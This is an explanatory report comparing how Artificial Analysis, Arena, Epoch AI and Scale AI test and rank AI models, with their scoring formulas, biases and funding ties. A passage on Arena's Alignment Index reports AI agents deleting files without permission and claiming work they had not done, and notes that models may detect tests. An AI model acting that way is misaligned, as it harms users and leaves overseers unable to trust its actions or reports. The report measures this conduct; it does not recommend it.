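# Artificial Analysis compared with Arena (LMArena), Epoch AI and other independent evaluators

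## The evaluators and how each gathers its results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores with most of the models they release. Several outside organisations test the same models and publish their own rankings. Four of the best known are Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company; Arena, a voting site that started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena; Epoch AI, a research institute; and Scale AI, a data-labelling company that runs the SEAL leaderboards.

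Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model. Arena asks people which of two answers they prefer. Epoch combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, most of which other people run. Scale has experts write difficult tasks and keeps some of them secret. Because the four gather different results, two of their rankings can disagree without either containing a mistake.

One argument for outside testing is that a laboratory grading its own model chooses both which benchmarks to report and the test conditions. Those conditions include the effort setting, which tells a model how much to reason before it answers and has labels such as "high" or "max", and the harness, the software that gives a model tools, turns and time limits during a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reached the public rankings in September 2026, scored differently in two harnesses on DrugDiscoveryBench, a set of 82 tasks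 from early drug research. In October, Scale Labs listed it at 68.7 in mini-SWE-agent and at 65.4 in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, both at max effort. The margins of error overlap, so the 3.3-point gap may be noise, but it is as large as the gap between Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the same board. Arena tried 21 pairings of model and harness on coding work and reported in September 2026 that the choice of harness can also change the cost considerably, even where success rates are close.

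An outside evaluator can at least make these choices once and apply them to every model. It usually reaches the models through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model for a fee, so it gets roughly what a paying customer gets. Using the API also gives the laboratory the test questions, which is a serious problem for an evaluator that wants to keep them secret.

Many tasks, such as writing a market analysis, have no answer key for a program to check against, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses. Arena found that such judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Arena has an interest in this finding because its business depends on human votes, but other evaluators also design their methods to account for the bias.

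### Artificial Analysis: the same tests for every model

Artificial Analysis itself runs every test behind its headline score, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine tests covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company gives each model the tasks with clear instructions and no worked examples. It sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 0 for models that do not reason before answering and to 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value. Models without reasoning may produce up to 16,384 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), while reasoning models may produce as many as their developer allows.

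If the API returns an error, the software retries the request up to 30 times. Staff review any request that fails 30 times, and the company withholds results distorted by persistent failures. The software does not retry wrong answers, and in general only the model's first answer counts. For several tests, the company runs the test three or five times and averages the scores.

The tests vary a lot. HLE-Diamond consists of 1,000 short-answer questions, and a language model checks whether each answer matches the key. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives the model 66 command-line tasks, and automatic tests determine whether each result passes. AA-Briefcase is closer to office work, with 91 tasks from four simulated projects and thousands of source files such as spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts. The model works in Artificial Analysis' own harness, Stirrup, for up to 500 turns without internet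 access, and submits finished files.

For AA-Briefcase, the company uses panels of three judges, one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce favouritism towards any one family of models. The software picks one of the three to give each verdict. This spreads the bias across laboratories, but the other two judges cannot outvote a biased verdict on a particular answer.

Artificial Analysis says that it evaluates all models under identical conditions. This is true with small exceptions, since temperature and output limits can follow the developer's advice. The exceptions seem reasonable, because a reasoning model that ran out of tokens halfway through a proof would get a low score that did not reflect its ability. The company also calls the index more useful than any other metric for comparing language models, but that depends on what one wants to know. The index is mainly text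 and entirely in English, and the company warns that it may not apply to every use.

Artificial Analysis also tracks speed and price. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, under the method that took effect on 3 November 2026, the company sends the same prompts every six hours to every endpoint (a hosted copy of a model that a provider sells access to). Three workloads use prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and a fourth uses tasks with tool calls over many turns. Output speed is the number of tokens received divided by the total time from sending the request to receiving the last token. The published figure is an average over the past five days, and a request that fails on the provider's side counts as a speed of zero. All the traffic comes from one Google data-centre region in the central United States, which may favour providers with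 servers nearby.

Providers have an incentive to recognise the tester and serve it faster than other customers, so Artificial Analysis repeats measurements from accounts that look like an ordinary developer's and investigates when the results differ. Its terms forbid providers to single out its traffic or route it to reserved hardware, and it may delist or publicly name a provider that does so.

Price per token alone is a poor guide to what a model costs to use, because some models write far more tokens than others to reach the same answer. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines a cost per task, which multiplies the tokens a model used on the index by their prices and divides by the number of tasks, with each test weighted as it is in the index. In 2025, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to test OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and $109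 to test GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Twelve reasoning models together cost about $5,200 to test, and more than 80 others about $2,400. The company also calculates time per task, using token counts and measured speed rather than timing the test runs themselves.

### Arena: votes, and since June 2026 behaviour

On Arena there is no fixed set of questions. A user types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models, then votes for the better one. The names appear only afterwards, and Arena discards any vote that comes in after that point, as the investment analysts at Contrary Research describe. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it gets a place in the ranking. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, at least one of the two models in every match must be open to the public, and Arena may show new and leading models more often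 than others, so that their ratings settle sooner. Once voting on a public model has begun, Arena will not pause it, and it publishes the score at the end. (Laboratories can also test unreleased models under anonymous labels and receive those results privately.)

Arena keeps separate rankings for different kinds of work and adds a model to them at different times. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Astra, at max effort, entered the web-development ranking on 5 September 2026, the agent ranking on 8 September and the text ranking on 11 September. It entered the rankings for documents and images on 13 September and the one for search on 13 October. A statement about a model's place "on Arena" therefore means very little unless it names the ranking.

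Arena's voters and their prompts also change. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into matches between two models, and in May it began counting those votes. The prompts in these chats are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. The new votes also introduced two biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates both biases and corrects for them in most of the rankings that use these votes. The correction is good practice, but Arena scores from April and June still come from somewhat different mixtures of questions.

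A vote between two answers suits a chat reply better than it suits a long job, such as building an application. For such jobs Arena launched Agent Arena on 4 June 2026. Users bring real work, the site assigns a model to each session at random, and the ranking depends on what happens next. The first version used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages
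- whether the model managed to fix a mistake after a correction
- how fast it recovered from errors on the command line
- whether it tried to call tools that do not exist

Random assignment makes these signals usable. If users picked their own models, experts with hard problems might all choose the same one and lower its results. With random assignment, the sessions each model gets are alike on average, as in a clinical trial, so a difference in outcomes reflects the model. The sample is also large. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week, and code writing was the biggest category at 17.5%.

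Arena's correction signal originally measured only what a model did after a user corrected it, so a model that got things right the first time got no credit for doing so. The command-line signal had the same flaw. Arena redefined the correction signal on 30 September and the command-line signal on 12 October, when it reported that many models had shifted. It revised the method again on 18 November and has promised recalculated scores for the earlier months. Until those are available, a rise or fall across these dates may come from the changed definitions alone.

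On 8 October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It counts actions the user did not authorise, claims or facts attributed to the wrong source, and "deceptive completion", where a model reports work it has not done. Arena found failures even in the best models, such as deleting files without permission. It placed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. The sessions are real work, so a model is less likely to identify them as tests. However, the index can only count bad behaviour that a person or program detects, and well-hidden false reports of success are the hardest to count.

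Arena also uses that attraction as its general argument for itself. In its October funding announcement, quoted in Chinese in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in actual use.

### Epoch AI: many benchmarks, few of its own

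The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's overall measure, draws on results from many sources. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models as of September 2026. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including several versions of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards, including the time-horizon measurements of the evaluation group METR. For the remaining 14, it uses scores that the models' developers reported. Nearly all of these 14 are older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, which matter mostly for placing older models on the scale.

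Astra would enter the index once it had at least four scores. Some might come from Epoch's own runs and others from sources like the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work that Scale also lists. Astra's score on that test was 20.83 in October 2026. When a model has several results on one benchmark, from different effort settings or providers, Epoch keeps the highest.

This mixture gives Epoch AI broader coverage than any single testing programme. The benchmarks span 2023 to the present, and Epoch AI presents the index as a way to compare models over periods long enough for any one benchmark to become saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. An organisation that ran everything itself would have to pay to run dozens of benchmarks on every new model, and could hardly test models that their makers have withdrawn.

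The scores therefore come from uneven conditions. One model's coding score may come from a benchmark author's harness at high effort, and another's from a better harness at maximum effort. Keeping the highest score is a sensible way to estimate what a model can do at its best, but it favors famous models, which people test more often, because the best of five results tends to be higher than the best of two.

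A benchmark run in-house can also be flawed. The first version of FrontierMath turned out to have an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers and 40% in the top one. Epoch AI rescales the old scores to allow for this, and uses the second version's score when a model has been tested on both.

The sources also overlap. FrontierCode, a test of code changes, is used in both the ECI and the Intelligence Index, perhaps in different versions. Humanity's Last Exam appears in some form in Epoch's data, Artificial Analysis' index and Scale's leaderboards. When these rankings agree, it is partly because they use some of the same questions.

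### Scale AI: expert tasks, some of them private

Scale AI started the SEAL leaderboards to address problems it lists as contamination, inconsistent reporting and unverified expertise. Contamination means that test questions were in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Scale responded by keeping its test sets private, publishing its methods and using experts whose credentials it had checked. In March 2026 it moved this work into a new research hub, Scale Labs.

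Scale Labs was still actively updating its leaderboards in late 2026. On its October page, 16 of the 19 boards had a newly added model among the top three. The exceptions were DistressBench, which tests crisis support; Fortress, which covers national-security risks; and one of the three audio boards. The list of boards also changes quickly. Scale added 15 benchmarks in 2025, according to *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025).

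Experts design SEAL's tasks and write its grading criteria, and language models then apply those criteria at scale. The caution about LLM judges therefore applies here too.

Scale Labs says that it combines private and open-source datasets, but its overview does not show which boards use private ones. The distinction was clearest for SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test. In April 2026, Scale AI ranked models separately on a public set and on a private set drawn from commercial code. By October, the page listed two second-version boards instead, and the description of both mentions only public open-source repositories.

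Private questions stay private only until the first test, because testing a model through its API sends them to the laboratory's servers. Scale Labs therefore has a rule that a model can appear only the first time its maker encounters the prompts. Taken literally, the rule would allow each laboratory one round per test set. Yet the top three models on Scale's finance board in October were all from Meta: Muse Spark 1.1, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, which Arena had added to its own rankings in July, September and October. Presumably the rule covers only some of the test sets, or Scale applies it loosely.

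Scale also built a competitor to Arena, called SEAL Showdown. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, complained that popular public leaderboards relied on hobbyists and had little information about who was voting. Showdown's votes came from people in Scale's network of contributors, whose country, age, language and education the company could verify. They got free access to leading models for everyday use, and the app occasionally asked them to compare two answers, which they could decline. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that they were not paid to participate. Scale therefore knew much more about its voters than Arena knows about its own, but people who sign up to do data work for an AI company are not a sample of the general public either.

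In March 2026 Scale extended Showdown to speech. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes careful controls. The app held back both answers until both were ready, and it changed the voice of the user's current model so that nobody could recognise it. In May the text ranking was still collecting votes, and the Scale Labs page showed 55,200 for one OpenAI model. By September the Scale Labs home page had no Showdown section, and the October list of leaderboards omits it. It is unclear whether Scale has closed Showdown or only moved it out of view, but it is not safe to rely on as a current source.

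### Who pays

Arena has the most visible conflict of interest, because the companies it ranks are also its customers. Since September 2025 it has sold a service called AI Evaluations, which gives laboratories and other businesses detailed analysis drawn from its users' feedback. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, June 2026) reported the same figure and noted that the income depends on use and does not recur like a subscription. The market researchers at Sacra think the early revenue came from a small number of large customers, mainly leading laboratories and big enterprises, which would make Arena vulnerable to losing any one of them.

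In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its valuation in January was $1.7 billion.

None of this shows that Arena manipulates its rankings. It has published its ranking code and releases part of its data, so outsiders can check at least some of the calculations. A subtler worry is the conversation data that Arena shares with laboratories that test unreleased models. The data is meant to help them improve those models, but a laboratory can also use it to tune its next model to the tastes of Arena's voters. When Scale launched Showdown, it presented its data policy as a difference from Arena. Gu promised that Scale would not sell or share data resembling the live ranking's data from the previous 60 days.

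Artificial Analysis offers some of its data through a free API and has a commercial API for partners, according to its *API Documentation (Free API)*. Laboratories and hosting companies are likely buyers of this data, and Artificial Analysis also ranks them. This raises the same question about conflicts of interest as with Arena, but there is less public information to answer it.

Epoch is a non-profit that has long received grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and has also taken money from AI laboratories. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a striking FrontierMath score for its o3 model. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, and its researchers helped write it, though Epoch states that the index is its own independent product.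 The FrontierMath arrangement seems more serious, since access to the questions could directly affect a score, while the ECI's method is public and anyone can rerun the code.

Scale has the most complicated ties to the developers whose models it tests. It sells them training data, and in June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, while Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. In October 2026, Meta's Muse models ranked first on five of Scale Labs' 19 leaderboards: finance, law, crisis support, tool use, and knowing when to ask a person for help. None ranked in the top three on any of the software-engineering leaderboards. These results could reflect what Meta's models are good at and are not evidence of favouritism. Still, a reader relying on one of the five first-place results should ideally look for a similar result from an evaluator in which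 Meta has no stake.

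## How raw results become a single score

Artificial Analysis, Arena and Epoch AI each reduce thousands of results to one number per model. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of test scores, Arena fits ratings to votes, and Epoch estimates a hidden capability from an incomplete table of benchmark results. Each calculation depends on assumptions that can change which model ranks higher.

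### The Intelligence Index: a weighted average

Artificial Analysis divides version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index into four categories, each worth 25% of the total. Every test produces a score between 0 and 1. The company multiplies each score by the test's weight and adds the results, so a model with a perfect score on every test would get 100.

| Category | Test | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
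| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research tasks on the command line | 15% |
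| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge (10%) and not guessing (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10% |

Very different models can get the same total. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at max effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A model could get 65 by scoring 65% in every category, or by scoring 80% on knowledge work and coding and 50% in the other two. If coding counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the uneven model would score 68 and the even one would still score 65. The choice of weights is the publisher's judgement of what matters, and no data can settle which weights are right.

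The scoring rules inside each test also affect the total. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, and an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. If a task has 13 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass the task about 51% of the time. At 99% per criterion, it would pass 88% of the time, and if all the tasks were like this one, the improvement would add 1.8 points to the index. On AutomationBench-AA and FrontierCode, a task scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail or fails a blocking check. Such strict scoring makes more sense for work that nobody will check afterwards than for a user who is happy to fix small mistakes.

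AA-Omniscience enters the index in two parts. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, has a weight of 10%. The hallucination rate is how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer, and one minus this rate has a weight of 5%. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4% would gain 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 points, the same as if it answered 825 more of the 3,000 questions correctly. A model that declined every question would get all 5 points for not guessing and none for accuracy.

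AA-Briefcase needs a conversion, because its result is a rating on the Elo scale, which chess uses for the strength of players. The formula is

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. The reference model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort, has a fixed rating of 1000, so it scores 0.25 and gets 3.75 of the 15 available points. An extra 200 Elo points add 0.1 to the score and 1.5 points to the index. To gain the same 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model would have to pass about 10 more of the 66 tasks.

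The number 2000 in the formula therefore works like a second weight. If it were 1000, each gap between two models on AA-Briefcase would count double, as long as both stayed within the limits. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so new models do not change older scores. It may update the constants as models improve.

A weighted average also relies on two convenient assumptions that aren't obviously true. The first is that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another at a fixed rate. The second is that a gain from 20% to 30% on a test is worth the same as a gain from 85% to 95%.

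### Arena: ratings from votes

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. On the Elo scale, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

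In its text ranking of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) placed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) first with a score of 1527 and Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) eighth with 1502. The 25-point difference means that Carbon should win about 54% of decisive votes between the two. A single user would hardly notice this advantage, even though the models are seven places apart.

Arena fits the ratings by logistic regression, which finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. According to its *FAQ*, Arena chose Bradley–Terry because it has a long record with paired comparisons, is efficient and makes it easy to add other variables. The original Elo method updates ratings after each game, which suits chess players because their strength changes. A released model should mostly stay the same, so fitting all the votes together is reasonable.

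Only differences between ratings are meaningful. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe multiplying the regression coefficients by 400 and adding 1000, a step they call "purely cosmetic". Their description omits the conversion to base 10 that the chess formula needs. Taken literally, it would give a model with a 25-point lead an expected win rate of only 51.6%.

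The published margins of error suggest that Arena uses the chess scale. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, gave Carbon a margin of ±10 points from 4,262 votes. A rough calculation from that many votes gives about ±10 on the chess scale and ±24 on the other scale. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

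The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for ties. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the ratings closer together. Arena also publishes a text ranking that leaves ties out, and its vote counts suggest that roughly a quarter of votes are ties. The gap between first and eighth place was 31 points in that ranking and 25 points on the main board at about the same time. The choice hardly matters for the example above, because both gaps correspond to a win rate of about 54%.

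A more serious assumption is that one rating per model is enough. If model A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the ratings imply that A will beat C 69% of the time. They cannot represent a cycle in which C usually beats A, which could occur if, for example, users cared about different qualities in different pairs of models. The rating also averages over the prompts users happened to send.

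### Corrections for style and other biases

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran Arena at the time, introduced style control to remove this effect. It added four variables to the regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. In simplified form, the regression becomes

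log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + style effect × (style of A − style of B)

The regression estimates the style effect and the models' strengths together from all the votes. Suppose users pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A model that wins 60% of its votes with longer answers then gets the same rating as its opponents, because length accounts for its extra wins. The published rating estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

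Style control can change a model's rank substantially. Arena ranked a Xiaomi model 11th on a text board without style control. On a somewhat later board with it, what appears to be the same model ranked 31st, with almost the same number of votes. An OpenAI model apparently rose from 43rd to 23rd. New models and votes account for some of these changes, but probably not most.

The correction assumes that style is separate from quality. Sometimes an answer is longer because it contains more useful material, and style control then takes away credit the model deserved. The effects of style also vary between tasks. In August 2025 Arena noticed that they differed between search and ordinary chat, and it made the uncorrected ratings the default for search while it studied the problem.

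In May 2026, Arena added corrections for position bias and same-company bias, which also work by adding one variable each to the regression. The regression estimates only the average size of each bias, so it cannot fully remove a bias that affects some companies' models more than others.

Arena also filters and reweights the votes:

- It limits repeats of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes.
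- It discards conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name, which account for less than 4%.
- Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.
- Since July 2025 it has given less weight to matches that appear often, so that heavily sampled models do not dominate. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties in the ranking.

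### Rank spread

Arena publishes a raw rank, which is a model's place by score, and a rank spread, which is the range of places that the margins of error allow. The best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose entire intervals lie above the model's own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own.

For the week of 16–22 November, IT之家 gave Fable 5.2 a score of 1503 ± 9, one point more than on Arena's own page. Its interval ends at 1512. The intervals of Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which is in second place, start above that, at 1517 and 1515. Gemini 4 Neon is in third place with 1513 ± 9, so its interval starts at 1504 and overlaps Fable's. Fable's best possible rank is therefore 3, and it is still 3 with Arena's score of 1502.

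Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a cautious rule. Argon scored 1520 ± 5 that week and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1511 ± 6, so their intervals overlap. But one score is unlikely to be much too high while the other is much too low. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(5² + 6²), or about 8 points, and the actual difference was 9. For a single comparison chosen in advance, this is fairly good evidence that Argon is ahead. Someone who checks dozens of pairs should expect a few such differences by chance.

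### The same method with LLM judges

The methods have partly converged, because Artificial Analysis also fits ratings to pairwise comparisons. In AA-Briefcase, LLM judges compare two models' files for the same task and decide which has the better analysis and which has the better presentation. Other judges mark each submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Artificial Analysis turns the pass-or-fail results into artificial matches, then combines them with the analysis and presentation comparisons into one Elo rating.

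Version 1.1 introduced Crowd-BT, an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows for unreliable judges. If q is the probability that a judge's choice reflects the models' real strengths and not the reverse, the formula is

P(judge picks A) = q × P(A beats B) + (1 − q) × P(B beats A)

If A should win 80% of the time and q is 0.9, the judge will pick A only 74% of the time. Ordinary Bradley–Terry would turn this into a lead of 182 points, whereas Crowd-BT recovers the full 241. Artificial Analysis estimates q from past judgments. It found that the change mostly preserved the order of the models.

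Arena's voters make careless choices too. Arena removes the most erratic ones, but the statistical model it describes has no such term for the rest, so careless votes probably make the AI models look closer in quality than they are. More importantly, an Arena rating reflects the preferences of the site's visitors, whereas much of an AA-Briefcase rating reflects judgments of work quality by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

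Elo scores from different leaderboards are not comparable. Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-5.5 at 1000 on AA-Briefcase, but on GDPval-AA, another test of office work, it fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Arena's scale is unrelated to either of these.

### Epoch AI: item response theory

A simple average would not work on Epoch's data, because different models have taken different benchmarks. A strong model tested only on hard benchmarks could look worse than a weak one tested on easy ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a solution from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. For each model it estimates a capability, which is the ECI score, and for each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

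expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is very close to Bradley–Terry, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

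| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the range, a gain of ten percentage points corresponds to about 5 ECI points on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper curve separates models of similar capability better, but over a narrower range. The formula gives an expected ARC-AGI score of 98.4% for a model at 165 ECI points and 99.8% for one at 175, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish them.

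Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation, because scores near either end of the scale are weak evidence of capability. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each, and publishes the average and a 90% interval. To fix the scale, it sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150. These two models therefore have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In Epoch's data, the interval is 3.6 points wide for GPT-5 Pro, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, and 5.9 points wide for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7. Some widening is expected, because any error in the distance between the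 two anchors grows as the scale extends beyond them.

The ECI doesn't use hand-chosen weights. It estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so an erratic benchmark has less influence than a consistent one. But Epoch still decides which benchmarks to include, and including many coding tests gives coding more influence. The ECI also treats each benchmark as separate evidence, so two benchmarks that test nearly the same skill count twice, which can make the intervals too narrow.

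Giving each model a single capability number also assumes that strengths rise together. Under the formula, a model with a higher ECI should do better on every benchmark. If one model is better at mathematics and another is better at coding, the method has to treat part of that pattern as noise. I expect this assumption to matter more when comparing two leading models from the same month than when comparing models released years apart, because the newer model is then usually better at almost everything.

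In October 2026, Scale Labs still ranked models separately on each test, so readers had to decide for themselves how much each test mattered. Its voting project, Showdown, did produce an overall rating, also with a Bradley–Terry model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes corrections for length and formatting, as on Arena, and another for loading time, since users may mark down a good answer that arrives slowly.

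## Where the rankings agree and disagree, and why

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on both the Intelligence Index and the ECI. On Arena's text ranking, Fable 5.2 was eighth and OpenAI had no model in the top 15. Much of this gap comes from the kind of work each ranking covers, since Fable 5.2 is first on Arena's own rankings for coding and agent work. This explains less of the gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is lower on those rankings too.

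### Shared tests

Tests that also appear in Epoch AI's ECI, in the same or a similar form, make up 35% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. FrontierCode accounts for 15%. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accounts for 10%, while the ECI uses scores on Humanity's Last Exam itself. The other 10% is Terminal-Bench, which the two indexes use in different versions.

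Some overlaps are less direct. Epoch includes APEX-Agents, a set of 452 professional-service tasks, in the ECI. Artificial Analysis also runs it but reports the result separately from its index. The ECI also includes GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. Artificial Analysis dropped its own version of GDPval from its index in version 5.0.

Only three or four of Epoch's 59 tests are also in Artificial Analysis's index, but they can make up much of the evidence on a new model. A model can enter the ECI with only four scores, and if two of them come from Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierCode, half of its ECI evidence comes from shared tests. A leaked question or a wrong answer key could then raise the model's score on both indexes.

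Arena's votes are more independent. Epoch's website shows Arena's web-development results, on a page called *Text Arena (Coding)*, but the ECI does not include them. Agreement between Arena and either Artificial Analysis or Epoch is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between those two.

### The rankings in late November 2026

| Model | Arena text ranking, 22 November | Intelligence Index v5 | ECI |
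|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1st, 1527 | 60 | – |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 4th, 1512 | 44 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 8th, 1502 | 65 | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | not in top 15 | 62 | about 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | not in top 15 | 57 | 169 |

The effort settings apply only to Arena and the Intelligence Index, because Epoch takes each model's best result on each benchmark at any setting. A dash marks a missing score. GPT-6.2 Astra's index score is calculated from the 5-point gain over GPT-6 Astra reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Muse Wonder's 44 comes from Artificial Analysis' November article on Meta's Muse Ember. The ECI scores of 174 and 169 are from Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. A few days later, Hong (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra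 at real work?*

The table has no SEAL column because Scale Labs' October boards are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The boards do include Muse Wonder, which was among the top three in finance despite its score of 44 on the Intelligence Index.

ECI scores can change even when a model doesn't. An earlier Epoch analysis by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166, three points below its November score. Presumably new benchmark results changed the fit. Lee scored Astra only two points above Claude Fable 5.1, so comparing ECI scores from different dates could easily reverse the order of models this close.

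Arena and Epoch agree well over longer periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose Epoch score is fixed at 130, ranked 204th or 239th on Arena's text ranking, depending on the version. GPT-5, fixed at 150, ranked 113th at high effort, and Fable 5.2, which scored 174, ranked eighth. The two disagree mostly about the newest models.

Among those models, first place leads fifteenth by only 34 points on Arena, which corresponds to winning 55% of decisive votes between them. In IT之家's figures for the same week, Muse Wonder leads Fable 5.2 by 8 points, but the margin of error for that difference is about 11 points. Arena's data is therefore consistent with the two models being equally good at chat. This can be true even if Artificial Analysis is right to put them 21 points apart, because it tests much harder work.

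### Chat and harder work

Arena's web-development ranking also relies on votes, so comparing it with the text ranking shows the effect of changing the task while keeping mostly the same method. In late November, Fable 5.2 at the "xhigh" setting was first in web development with 1824 ± 16. Gemini 4 Carbon was fourth with 1769, and GPT-6.2 Astra was fifth with 1766. Fable's 55-point lead over Carbon means it would win about 58% of decisive votes between the two, compared with about 46% in text chat. The two rankings may draw different voters, but that probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

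Fable 5.2 has a larger lead on longer jobs. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers more than a million agent sessions, it scored 1487 on 22 November, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in second place. GPT-6.2 Astra was sixth and Carbon seventh. Muse Wonder Full, which is related to the model in the table, was eighteenth.

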